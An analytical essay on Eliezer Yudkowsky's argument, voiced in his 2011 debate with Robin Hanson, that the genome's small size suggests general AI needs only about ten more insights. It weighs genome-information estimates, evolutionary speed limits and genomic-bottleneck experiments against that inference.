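# Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument from genome size to the number of insights needed for general AI

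## What did Yudkowsky argue from the size of the genome, and where?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. In June 2011, in a live debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that the human genome holds too little information to specify a very complicated brain. He also estimated that researchers needed about ten more major insights before they could build a mind. He made the two remarks close together, and they suggest the argument that general intelligence probably rests on a modest number of deep ideas because the genome is small.

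Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and had worked for nine years as an AI researcher. He and Yudkowsky had been arguing since late 2008, at first on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate. They argued about the "intelligence explosion", or "foom", which is rapid growth in an AI's ability that comes from the AI improving itself. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper Yudkowsky quotes at the start of his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good reasoned that a machine far better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a successor better than itself.

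Hanson agreed that machines would take over much of the world's thinking and that the economy might grow much faster as a result, but he doubted that this would happen in one place. Yudkowsky thought it could, and borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the scenario. *Foom & Doom 1* outlines the typical version, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

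The number of missing insights mattered to both Yudkowsky and Hanson because a small team might pull far ahead of everyone else if AI lacks only a few large ideas and the team finds the last of them, but no team is likely to gather thousands of small improvements alone. Hanson had leaned towards thousands from the start. In a post of 15 November 2008, he wrote that most tools need a few key insights and also many small ones that build up among a large community of makers and users.

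A genome is an organism's complete DNA sequence. A base pair is one letter of that sequence and has four possible values. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so a base pair holds at most two bits. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, so it holds at most about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes at eight bits to the byte. Junk DNA is DNA whose exact sequence makes no difference to the organism's fitness.

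Hanson supplied two more terms during the debate, architecture and content. A mind's architecture is its general structure and methods of learning, and its content is its knowledge, skills, routines and strategies.

### The 2011 passage

Hanson had just compared the brain to New York City. He said that a brain is powerful because it has an enormous amount in it, far more than one or two clever algorithms, and that machines would somehow have to acquire all of that. Yudkowsky answered by pointing to the process that made the brain. He said that natural selection is a single, simple algorithm, and so slow that one can put numbers on its speed. If two parents have sixteen children and the population stays level, all but two of the children must die or fail to reproduce. Cutting sixteen to two is three bits of selection in a generation. He mentioned one calculated limit on the order of one bit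 per generation and another argument that allows a faster rate.

He then turned to the genome, which he put at 750 megabytes, most of it repetitive and "almost certainly junk", with about thirty thousand genes. He concluded that the brain is "simply not a very complicated artifact" compared with Microsoft's Windows Vista operating system. He clarified that he called the brain simple because at least 90% of the genome is junk and the thirty thousand genes have to serve the whole body, "never mind the brain", not because of the 750-megabyte figure itself.

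Those figures leave at most 75 megabytes for the whole body, so the brain's share must be smaller. Yudkowsky did not spell out that subtraction, and he gave no size for Vista, so the comparison is loose. He also granted that the brain uses its complexity far more effectively than Vista does and probably contains design principles that Microsoft does not know.

Yudkowsky also pointed to the anatomy of the cerebral cortex, which has fifty-two major areas on each side that anatomists can tell apart by the local pattern of the tissue. He thought this did not look all that complicated, and said it was a shock that something so simple could be so powerful and so hard to understand.

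He then turned to the number of insights, which he warned was one of the "more intuitive, less easily quantified" parts of his case. His method was to read two books, *The MIT Encyclopedia of Cognitive Sciences* and *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He found an insight into the nature of causality in Pearl's book and used it as his unit of size. He then asked how many more insights of that size are missing, given what the encyclopedia seems to show that science does and does not understand. He answered "probably about ten", and said that the number was definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred.

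That estimate does not use any figure about DNA, so a reader of the same two books could still have arrived at ten if the genome had turned out twice as large. If the genome figures are right, they support the earlier claim that the brain's inherited design is simple. That claim removes one reason to expect a thousand deep insights, but it does not indicate whether the number is closer to five or fifty.

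Yudkowsky spoke of ten *more* insights, meaning those the field still lacked in 2011, on top of Pearl's work and whatever else it already had. The total number of ideas behind general intelligence would be larger, and he gave no figure for it. He was also counting insights that people would have to comprehend before they could build a mind, which assumes that builders must understand what they build.

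About ten minutes later, Yudkowsky gave a much smaller number, replying to Hanson that "you just need one or two". Hanson had objected that the basement scenario needs a series of powerful architectural discoveries, because a machine that hardly knows anything would have to outcompete the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's example was human evolution, in which natural selection built up content over millions of years and then one new architecture appeared that could generate content in hours.

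The one or two insights are those that could put the winning project ahead of its rivals, so they don't revise the figure of ten, which counts all the insights the field still needs to build a working mind. A team might take eight insights from the published literature and find the last two itself. Yudkowsky's opening statement describes something close to this, with the basement team combining some new deep insights of its own with those that other scientists have published.

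He returned to the general idea several times that evening without mentioning DNA. When asked about governments and AI, he compared building a mind with building a star. He said we know a star is hard to build because it requires gathering a very large amount of hydrogen in one place. Building a mind feels hard because we don't know how to do it at all, but he suspected the answer was "probably not very complicated in an absolute sense". Later he asked Hanson why anyone should expect the power of human intelligence to consist of a thousand pieces, and Hanson answered from the history of innovation. In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky said that, as far as he understood cognitive science, the mind has a number of major systems that do particular tasks and cooperate, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred little ones. He admitted this argument was hard to convey to anyone without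 the same background.

### A missing negation

Two transcripts give opposite meanings to the sentence just before the estimate. In the one that Hanson and Yudkowsky printed, Yudkowsky says that "what we can't say" about the brain is that it probably involves a thousand different deep mathematical insights. An earlier text, the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which Chris Hallquist posted on the forum Less Wrong, has "What can say about it is that it probably involves 1,000". Yudkowsky meant to deny the claim, so quoting the earlier version alone would misrepresent him.

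The book's version is almost certainly right. Hallquist warned that his transcript was not word for word, and his sentence is not grammatical: "can say" has no subject, so something has dropped out at exactly the place where the book has "we can't". A few lines further on, in both versions, Yudkowsky rules out a thousand. When the figure came up again later in the debate, he treated it as Hanson's view and asked him to defend it. The recording would settle the exact words, but the sense is hardly in doubt. (Hallquist's work on the transcript also led him to write *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a criticism of some of Yudkowsky's remarks about the brain.)

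Even with the negation restored, the sentence means only that we cannot claim a thousand insights are needed, which is weaker than saying a thousand are not needed. Yudkowsky took the stronger position only when he gave his estimate, for which he relied on his reading.

### The idea before and after 2011

Yudkowsky gave the figure of 750 megabytes nine years before the debate, in a paper with a very different emphasis. He wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) as a chapter for a book on general AI. A draft was circulating by 8 April of that year, when Houston (2002) quoted from it in a mailing-list reply, and Yudkowsky (2007) published the chapter under the same title. Its thesis is that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". Yudkowsky describes the mind as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another,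 as the body depends on the heart, and a mind that lacks an essential part stops working rather than working a little worse.

Yudkowsky spent much of the opening attacking the search for a single essence of intelligence, which he called "physics envy" and blamed for AI's past failures. He said researchers hoped to find one unifying principle, as physicists had, and built project after project around one idea, such as deduction or parallel processing. He told them to assume that the problem is always harder and deeper than it looks.

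Yudkowsky's emphasis had shifted by 2011. The 2002 draft begins by describing the brain's hundred billion neurons, its hundred trillion synapses and the fifty-two distinct areas in each hemisphere of the cortex, then says that intelligence does not come from a simple principle. In the 2011 debate with Hanson, he used the same fifty-two areas as evidence that the brain is not very complicated. Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, since ten insights are still a set of principles, and in 2011 he still said "definitely not one". But the 2002 draft gives little hint that he thought so few were needed.

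The draft does use the size of the genome near the end, but for another purpose. Yudkowsky considers whether some barrier could prevent human designers from ever specifying a system that learns and reasons, even though 750 megabytes of DNA can specify one, and he finds no reason to believe in such a barrier. He uses the DNA as proof that a specification of general intelligence exists, and draws no conclusion about how few ideas it contains. A little earlier, he predicts that the human design will include an "intimidatingly huge number of simple functional optimizations", with weaknesses, if anywhere, in its higher levels.

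A closer forerunner of the 2011 argument is a blog post of 4 November 2007, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. In it, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection is limited in what it can build, even over billions of years. He wrote that in mammals, copying errors affect about one base in a hundred million per generation, and that removing each harmful error takes one death on average. He put selection at roughly one bit per generation. He concluded that selection could keep no more than about a hundred million bases intact, so at two bits per base, all the DNA that matters in a human must fit into 25 megabytes.

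A comment under the post, evidently by Yudkowsky, extends the limit to the brain. He conceded that neurons begin to grow in complexity once they are exposed to the world, but said the "core learning algorithms" must still fit into the 25 megabytes. This is a sharper version of the first half of the 2011 argument, that the small genome limits the length of the inherited design and learning supplies the rest. The comment doesn't estimate how many ideas that design contains.

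Yudkowsky added a note acknowledging that his own computer simulation had not supported the calculation. The programmer Wei Dai had rewritten the simulation and reported a much looser limit, which, if it held in general, would allow the entire genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky asked readers not to cite his figure and to rely instead on the evolutionary biologist George Williams and on the low gene count from the Human Genome Project. In a later summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, Yudkowsky and other contributors repeated that simulations had not supported the argument. He seems to have accepted the correction, since in 2011 he argued from the share of junk DNA and the number of genes and left out the 25-megabyte figure.

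On 21 November 2008, Yudkowsky linked to the 2007 post in "Observing Optimization", part of his blog debate with Hanson. In December, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he attacked attempts to build AI without understanding intelligence. He compared the people who made them to alchemists, who memorised what acids do and never suspected that a science of atoms would make their problems tractable. The post makes no argument from the genome, but in the comments a reader who is evidently Hanson asked how often powerful insights occur and "how many we would need". Yudkowsky apparently replied that one should settle whether compact insights exist before asking how soon anyone will find them. The 2011 figure of ten insights reads like a late answer to Hanson's question.

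In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky approached the difficulty of AI by comparing evolution with human engineers. He returned to the DNA arithmetic years later in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written chat with the blogger Scott Alexander that followed a series of discussions from late 2021. He again starts from three billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes. He assumes ("Let's say") that 90% is junk and that a tenth of the rest describes how to wire up neurons, which leaves 7.5 megabytes for a brain with a hundred trillion synapses. In 2011 he had not estimated the brain's share.

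In 2011 Yudkowsky had used the small genome to suggest that a mind might be simpler to build than it looks, but now he used it to help explain why a mind built in the current way would not share human values. Alexander wanted to know why an AI should not pick up morality from reward and punishment, as a child seems to. Yudkowsky answered that children come with innate machinery, such as a knack for detecting cheats, and that evolution had to fit all of it into those 7.5 megabytes by a slow search among compact wiring rules. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers to reduce the network's errors, and he saw no reason why this should produce the same machinery. He gave no new count of missing insights, though he said he did not expect general AI to come entirely from what he called the "Stack More Layers" approach.

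## How much information about the brain can the genome hold?

Yudkowsky's 2011 figures leave about 75 of the genome's 750 megabytes for the whole body, after subtracting junk DNA. Biologists have since remeasured the quantities behind that estimate, and it has hardly changed. The brain's share of the 75 megabytes is much less certain, and so is a second limit, based on the speed of evolution.

### The inputs today

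The genome's length is the least doubtful figure. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* scored 2,852,623,265 human base pairs, which take up 713 megabytes at two bits each. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* gives 157 million base pairs as 5.1% of the genome, which implies a total of nearly 3.1 billion, or about 770 megabytes. Yudkowsky's figure of 750 megabytes lies between the two.

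Yudkowsky put the number of human genes at thirty thousand in 2011, but current catalogues list about twenty thousand that code for proteins. The number of genes is a poor guide to complexity, so the lower count is weak evidence that the brain is simple. *Information content of human intelligence and life*, by the mathematician Warren Smith (2006), lists 23,000 genes for humans and 20,000 for a roundworm, which has about three hundred neurons. Protein-coding sequence is also a small part of the DNA that matters. A protein of 450 amino acids takes 1,350 base pairs, so the sequences for twenty thousand such proteins would fit in about 7 megabytes.

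The share of the genome under selection matters most to the argument, and biologists estimate it by comparing species. Over the hundreds of millions of years that separate humans from fish, almost any base pair is likely to have mutated. If a base pair is still the same in both, selection has probably removed the animals in which it changed. As *The performance of genetic-constraint metrics varies significantly across the human noncoding genome* explains, current methods estimate how often a site would change without selection, then look for sites that have changed much less, which biologists call constrained.

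Comparisons between distant species miss DNA that became useful only recently. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) therefore compared pairs of mammals at a range of distances, looking for stretches with fewer insertions and deletions than chance would produce. It found that closer relatives share more constrained DNA, which means that useful DNA comes and goes as species evolve. The later Zoonomia project compared 240 mammals and estimated that at least 11.6% of the human genome is constrained, according to *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023). A companion paper from the project gives about 13%.

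| Estimate | Constrained share | Base pairs | Size at two bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rands and colleagues | 8.2% | 253 million | 63 megabytes |
| Zoonomia, as Ponting reports it | at least 11.6% | 332 million | 83 megabytes |
| Zoonomia companion paper | about 13% | about 371 million | 93 megabytes |

Some papers give figures of about 3%, but those count only the base pairs that a test can identify individually as constrained. Zoonomia could identify only about a third of the sequence it judged to be constrained in this way. Its method is also rough. It gave totals from 239 to 367 million base pairs for four other mammals, and the project could not tell whether the differences between species were real. Even so, Yudkowsky's assumption that a tenth of the genome matters has held up well.

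### What counts as functional

In 2012, the ENCODE project assigned a function to 80% of the human genome, which would raise the 75 megabytes to about 600. The project mapped biochemical activity by recording where cells copy DNA into RNA, where proteins attach to DNA and how cells pack it. Comparisons between species, however, suggest that no more than about 15% of the genome is functional, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020).

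Most of this dispute is about the word "function". Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, accept that much of the genome is biochemically active, but argue that for perhaps 90% of it the exact sequence has no effect on fitness. Zoonomia's data support this view. Of the 15.6 million sites it examined where regulatory proteins attach to DNA, 88% showed no conservation. An older argument compares the genome sizes of different species. By Smith's figures, a lungfish has about thirty times as much DNA as a human and a pufferfish about an eighth as much, and it is hard to believe that their designs differ by nearly that much.

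Some DNA matters without holding much information. Graur (2016), in *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution*, separates "literal" DNA, where selection acts on the order of the base pairs, from "indifferent" DNA, where it acts only on the DNA's presence. A study of roundworms, *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, found that selection removes most large insertions, deletions and rearrangements, even between genes. One possible reason is that a stretch of DNA keeps a gene at the right distance from its switch. Such a spacer could be essential, but it would add only its length to the design information. Specifying a length of up to a thousand base pairs takes about ten bits, while specifying their exact order takes up to two thousand. The estimates from species comparison are therefore more relevant to the size of a design than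 ENCODE's 80%, which is not a measure of it.

### Two bits is a maximum

Even constrained base pairs rarely carry their full two bits. Three base pairs can hold six bits, but in a gene they specify one of twenty amino acids or a stop signal, which needs only 4.4. The DNA site where a protein attaches can often vary a little in sequence or position and still work. For such reasons, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik write in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022) that constrained regions probably hold less than two bits per base pair.

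A deeper problem with counting constrained sites is that genes interact. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, start from the simple count, which gives at least 49 megabytes for humans, and then show that it can greatly overestimate the information selection has created. They use a standard model in which the effect of each site on fitness depends on every other site. A population with a random genome of five million sites reaches a local fitness peak after only about seventeen beneficial mutations. Any single change at that peak is harmful, so the simple count gives ten million bits, even though nearly all of the sequence is unchanged from its random start.

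Real genomes lie between that extreme and no interaction, so the model doesn't give a corrected figure for humans. But it shows that much of what selection now protects may be historical accident. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a similar point in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If a programmer could choose only a few bits of a program and chance supplied the rest, almost every bit of the finished program might still be needed for it to run.

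One correction goes in the other direction, because selection too weak to detect at a single site can add up over thousands of them. Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depended on a thousand sites, with selection only slightly influencing each one. The sites held about 0.09 bits each and 88 bits in total. Some of the information that specifies traits dependent on very many genes could therefore be in DNA that looks unconstrained, but nobody has measured how much.

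### Why there is no clean share for the brain

A neuron needs many of the same genes as a liver cell, because both burn sugar, build membranes and repair their DNA. Genes that guide the growth of the brain often guide other organs too. PAX6, for example, helps to form the forebrain, the eye and the pancreas. A count of all the sequence a living brain depends on will therefore include a large part of the 60 to 90 megabytes. The number is much smaller if we count only the sequence that the brain alone uses, but this leaves out shared genes that are essential for wiring it.

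Someone building a mind would want to know a third quantity, the amount of information that determines how the brain is wired and how it learns, excluding what only keeps its cells alive. Counting genes can't isolate this quantity. Yudkowsky later assumed a tenth, which gave him 7.5 megabytes. That fraction is not absurd, but he offered no measurement to support it, and a half or a hundredth would be about as easy to defend.

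### The limit from the speed of evolution

The speed of natural selection sets a second bound on the design. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first published in 1995. When each pair has N children on average, a species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. Yudkowsky's example of a family with sixteen children, which gives three bits of selection, is one case of this limit. Worden measures the gain in traits rather than in DNA. A population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed has gained one bit.

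The limit implies that humans have gained little genetic information since their line split from that of chimpanzees. If the split happened five million years ago and a generation lasts twenty years, there have been 250,000 generations. The human line could then have gained at most 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes, at one bit per generation, and about 94 kilobytes at three bits. This has to cover every change to the body as well as the brain. A somewhat earlier split or a longer generation would change the result only slightly.

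Worden applies the same reasoning to the whole brain. Animals have had brains for roughly half a billion years, which he takes to be 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, a share he picks "for illustration", the brain's design could hold at most ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. He concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates.

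All of these numbers depend on the assumption that a given amount of selection yields a fixed amount of information. The idea comes from the geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Motoo Kimura. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a variant through a population does not depend on how strongly selection favours it, and Kimura equated that number with the information gained. But *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes that the relation holds for asexual populations and fails when there is recombination, the shuffling of genes from two parents.

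Wei Dai explained the reason in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. If two parents each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones, shuffling gives some of their children 110 good genes and others only 90. If only the better children breed, the family loses ten bad genes in one generation, because each death removes many bad genes together.

The rule of one death per mutation, on which Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte limit depends, fails when organisms reproduce sexually. Under that rule, selection should be able to maintain about 200 sites at a mutation rate of 0.005 per site. In Wei Dai's simulation, which included sexual reproduction, selection kept about 947 of 1,000 sites intact. When another commenter removed sexual reproduction from the program, the number fell to roughly what the rule predicts.

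The physicist David MacKay had already reached a similar result for the speed of evolution. In his model, a sexual species can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is its genome size in bits. With the 10⁸ bits that Worden assumes for humans, that would be about ten thousand bits per generation.

Worden calls this result irrelevant to real organisms because MacKay adds up the effects of separate genes. A chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme fails, so he thinks fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. This objection is weaker than he suggests, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum without changing how individuals rank, and in MacKay's model only rank decides which of them breed. Stronger interaction, where a gene is useful only in particular combinations, would restore something like the old limit. Such interaction occurs, especially in complicated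 organs, but Worden doesn't show that it dominates. He also concedes that his own proof was not rigorous.

Hledík and colleagues have since proved a more general bound, that the information gained in a generation is at most k × N × C, where N is the size of the population, C measures how unequally its members reproduce, and k is 2 when selection acts on both parents. This is looser than the older limits by a factor of N, though a population can approach it only when selection on each site is weak. Strong selection mostly makes a variant spread quickly, which adds nothing to the final result, and it can yield as little as one bit per unit of C. Weak selection slightly shifts the odds at many sites and can yield up to N bits for the same C.

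For a population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Over 250,000 generations, that would be about 19 megabytes, roughly 200 times the larger of the two earlier figures. Hledík and colleagues do not believe evolution actually ran at this rate. Some selection was surely strong, and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

Comparing human and chimpanzee DNA suggests a lower ceiling. The two genomes are around 95% alike, so they differ at about 150 million base pairs, of which roughly half changed on the human side. If a tenth of those changes fell in functional DNA, they would hold less than 2 megabytes at two bits each. The true amount is probably well below that, since functional DNA changes more slowly than the rest and many of the changes will have had no effect.

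The gain could also be far smaller than 31 kilobytes, because much of selection goes into removing harmful mutations and useful ones take time to appear. In Worden's example, a new trait needs 40 bits of design and raises the number of offspring by 20%. It evolves in ten steps of about 130 generations each, or 0.03 bits per generation. At that rate the human line would have gained only about one kilobyte. But Worden lets just one trait evolve at a time, whereas a sexual species can improve many at once.

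The looser bounds also matter for junk DNA. *The Case for Junk DNA* argues that at most about 10% of the genome can be functional, because each person is born with 70 to 150 new mutations and the population can tolerate perhaps ten harmful ones per generation. Hledík and colleagues cite Galeota-Sprung and colleagues for the view that mutations do not severely limit the functional share. If that is right, the case for 10% rests on the comparisons between species.

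### Smith's estimate

Smith reaches a small number by another method. He treats human development as a pipeline that carries information from DNA through RNA and proteins to the growing brain, and he looks for the stage that carries the least. He thinks this is the proteome, by which he means the whole network of chemical reactions that a cell's proteins take part in. He thinks describing that network would take about 2.4 million bits, or 32 million if the many ways in which cells cut and join RNA also matter. He estimates that 2% of this information makes humans intelligent where other animals are not, which comes to 6 kilobytes in the first case and 81 in the second. His high-confidence upper bound is four times as much.

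These figures are close to the 31 and 94 kilobytes from the speed limit, but the agreement is weak evidence. Smith's two models differ by a factor of thirteen, and the result is directly proportional to the 2%. He also counts only an abstract description of the reactions, not the sequences of the proteins that carry them out. Like the chimpanzee calculation, his estimate concerns what humans have beyond other animals. His description of the entire cell network, before he takes the 2%, is 0.3 or 4 megabytes, which is a fairer comparison with estimates for a whole brain.

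The evidence supports a range from around one megabyte to several tens of megabytes for the complete inherited design of the brain, excluding anything the egg cell and the environment contribute. The lower end relies on Worden's and Smith's assumptions, and the upper end would require much of the constrained genome to serve the brain. The part that is new since the split from chimpanzees is most likely a few to several hundred kilobytes, and almost certainly under 2 megabytes.

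## Does a small genome mean that few insights are needed?

Yudkowsky never fully set out the inference from a small genome to a small number of ideas, but it runs roughly as follows. The genome is small, so the brain's inherited design is short, at only some megabytes. A short design contains few principles, and people can find a few principles. The genome is certainly small, but the other steps are less secure.

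### The genome needs a decoder

DNA can't build anything on its own. It needs an egg cell with working machinery to read it, a womb, and the laws of chemistry, which determine how each protein folds. If much of the brain's design comes from these, the length of the genome doesn't limit how complex that design can be.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil faced this objection in 2010. He had estimated that the genome's roughly 800 million bytes could be compressed to 50 million, and that half of those were for the brain, equivalent to a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers answered in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the brain's design is not in the genome. He called the genome the data and the process of development the program, because a brain emerges from a vast number of interactions between cells and their surroundings. Kurzweil replied that he was only answering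 people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code, and that he did not plan to derive the brain's design from DNA.

Myers (2010) then argued in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that when a process keeps adding information, the amount in its seed puts no upper bound on the total. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel chip does not reveal how much information went into Microsoft Word.

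Kolmogorov complexity makes the dispute more precise. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, in a chosen programming language. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. For any two languages A and B, and any object x,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

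where c is the length of an interpreter, a program in A that runs programs written in B. The constant c is the same for every x, so theorists usually ignore it. It can't be ignored here, because there is only one object of interest and its program is short. Language B might happen to include a single instruction that means "build a brain". The program in B would then be one instruction long, and the interpreter would contain the entire design.

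DNA is in effect a program in the language of the egg cell. To get the same result on a computer, a programmer would have to add an interpreter, such as a simulation of cell chemistry, and Myers was right that the interpreter could be large. His chip analogy is weaker, because programmers wrote Word and added it from outside, whereas interactions between cells follow from the DNA, the egg and the chemistry. These interactions make the brain look more complicated, but they don't lengthen the shortest program that would produce it.

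Chance and experience do add information. *Lost in translation* conservatively estimates the information in the brain's synapses at 10¹⁴ bits, far more than the genome can hold, and concludes that much of the brain's working architecture must differ from person to person. Myers pointed out that every pyramidal neuron (a common type of cell in the cortex) is unique, and that the genome does not specify the differences. But people are all intelligent despite differences in their detailed wiring, so someone building an AI doesn't need any particular version of that wiring. A machine can also get experience from cameras and teachers. Children grow up intelligent in very different surroundings, which suggests that those surroundings don't contain a detailed plan for a brain.

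The best reply about the decoder is that it did not evolve to build brains. Cells used much the same basic chemistry for more than a billion years before any animal had a brain, and they still use it to build livers and oak trees, so it would be a strange coincidence if it contained a shorthand for intelligence. However, the brain did adapt to the decoder. Evolution could only find designs that are easy to express in growing tissue, so a brain's design may well be shorter in DNA than in any computer language. Nobody knows how much shorter, though an engineer can also leave out whatever only serves to keep cells alive. On balance the brain's design is probably still short, but the megabyte figures do not measure the length of an equivalent computer program.

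### Growth may offer no shortcut

The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger accepts that the genome is a compact program, but doubts that anyone can get its result without running it. Princeton University Press writes in its summary of his book *The Self-Assembling Brain* that "the self-assembling brain knows no shortcuts." At each stage of growth, genes make products that change which genes become active next, so the brain can reach its final state only by passing through the earlier ones.

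One of his examples is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three states have eight possible combinations, so eight bits define the whole rule. Yet with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, and there is no known general method for finding the millionth row without doing most of the computation that leads to it.

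In TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), Hiesinger criticised AI researchers who say that a gigabyte of genome is far too little to specify intelligence, so all of it must be learned. He answered that growth can turn a gigabyte into much more information. Growth can't do this in Kolmogorov's sense, since the millionth row of a cellular automaton is fully described by the rule, the starting row and the number one million. Growth adds computation instead. His argument therefore leaves the design as short as before but makes it harder to find, because someone who can't predict what a growth rule will produce has to run it and see, and a human brain takes years to grow.

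Hiesinger's claim is mostly about human-like intelligence, for which he sees only the biological path. He also told TechTalks that nobody had yet shown a grown network doing something that ordinary deep learning cannot.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and his colleagues have tested how much of a network's wiring a small code can specify. They call the mismatch in size between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the human genome at about 10⁹ bits and the wiring of the cortex at 10¹⁵ or more. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also gives a gap of at least six orders of magnitude.

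Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, represented the genome. Given the labels of two neurons, it calculated the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair set all the connections in the large network. The researchers trained the large network on digits, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They used this approximation as the large network's starting point for the next round.

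At 322-fold compression, the small network produced wiring that recognised 94% of new digits with no further training, compared with about 98% for an ordinary trained network. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy fell to 79%. On a harder test with colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training.

These results support the idea that a large network can have a short description. They also show a shortcut of the kind Hiesinger doubts, at least for simple tasks, because the small network calculates each connection directly, without any growth. But compression of a few hundredfold is far short of a millionfold. The compressed wiring also encoded a skill, not a better way of learning. After their head start, the photograph networks learned no faster than networks that began from random wiring, and wiring compressed from the digit task slightly slowed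 a network learning to recognise clothes, although the first layers of a photograph network did transfer usefully to house numbers. A real genome may similarly use many of its bytes for instincts, such as a spider's web-building, that would be of little use to someone designing a general intelligence.

Later work suggests that compression is most effective where a design repeats itself. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a chain of identical modules and used a small network to generate the connections between them. One task was to say whether the last n digits of a stream of zeros and ones had an odd or even sum, for every n up to a limit. With 80 neurons per module and a limit of 40, the chain has 38 links of 6,400 connections each, or about 243,000 in total. The number of adjustable values rises in proportion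 to the limit when the chain is trained directly, but hardly rises with the generator. When the modules were small, the generated networks were also more robust to random damage to their connections.

*Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) addresses a problem closer to Hiesinger's, which is how networks can keep performing well as their structure changes with age. An animal has to survive at every stage of growth, so some of its genome must serve that purpose. Engineers can avoid this requirement by leaving a machine switched off until it is finished.

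### Bits do not count ideas

The size of the genome limits the number of principles it can hold, but the limit is too high to help in choosing between ten and a thousand. Suppose it takes a kilobyte, about a long paragraph, to write down one principle. A megabyte then has room for a thousand principles, the number Yudkowsky ruled out, and ten megabytes has room for ten thousand. A design of the same length could also contain a single principle and many settings.

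It isn't even clear how to count insights. The 2,000 numbers in the small digit network are a complete and very short design, but nobody could say how many insights they contain.

Hanson made a related objection on a mailing list in March 2016. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, quotes him as saying that even 100 megabytes can hold a great deal of complexity, and that tangled code without documentation could take "an awful long time to figure out". A full explanation of a short design can be much longer than the design itself. For example, Myers described RHEB, a protein only 184 amino acids long, whose effect depends on how it interacts with several other proteins in a pathway that controls cell growth. Biologists had to work that out by experiment.

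Smigrodzki replied that the midbrain and the structures below it are indeed tangled and hardwired, while the cortex is modular and probably runs one fairly uniform algorithm. Kurzweil had similarly said that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. This is the best support for inferring few principles from a short design, but it comes from anatomy, and a uniform cortex would be a reason to expect few principles whatever the size of the genome.

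Chris Hallquist's *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, posted in July 2012, argues that the brain is less uniform than this. Damage to a particular region removes particular abilities, and these are the same in different people. A patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks could describe a glove, including its five "outpouchings", but did not recognise it as a glove. Damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area can leave people speaking fluent sentences that make no sense.

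Where neuroscientists understand the brain's wiring, it is often specialised for one task. For example, some neurons that help locate sounds respond only when signals from both ears arrive at the same time. The fibres leading to them vary in length, so each neuron detects a different delay between the ears. Other wiring must come from learning. Researchers found a neuron in one patient that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, and no genome could specify a neuron for every celebrity. But such neurons appear only in some parts of the brain, so Hallquist inferred that the machinery for this kind of learning is itself specialised and probably somewhat complicated. He suspected the same of the language areas.

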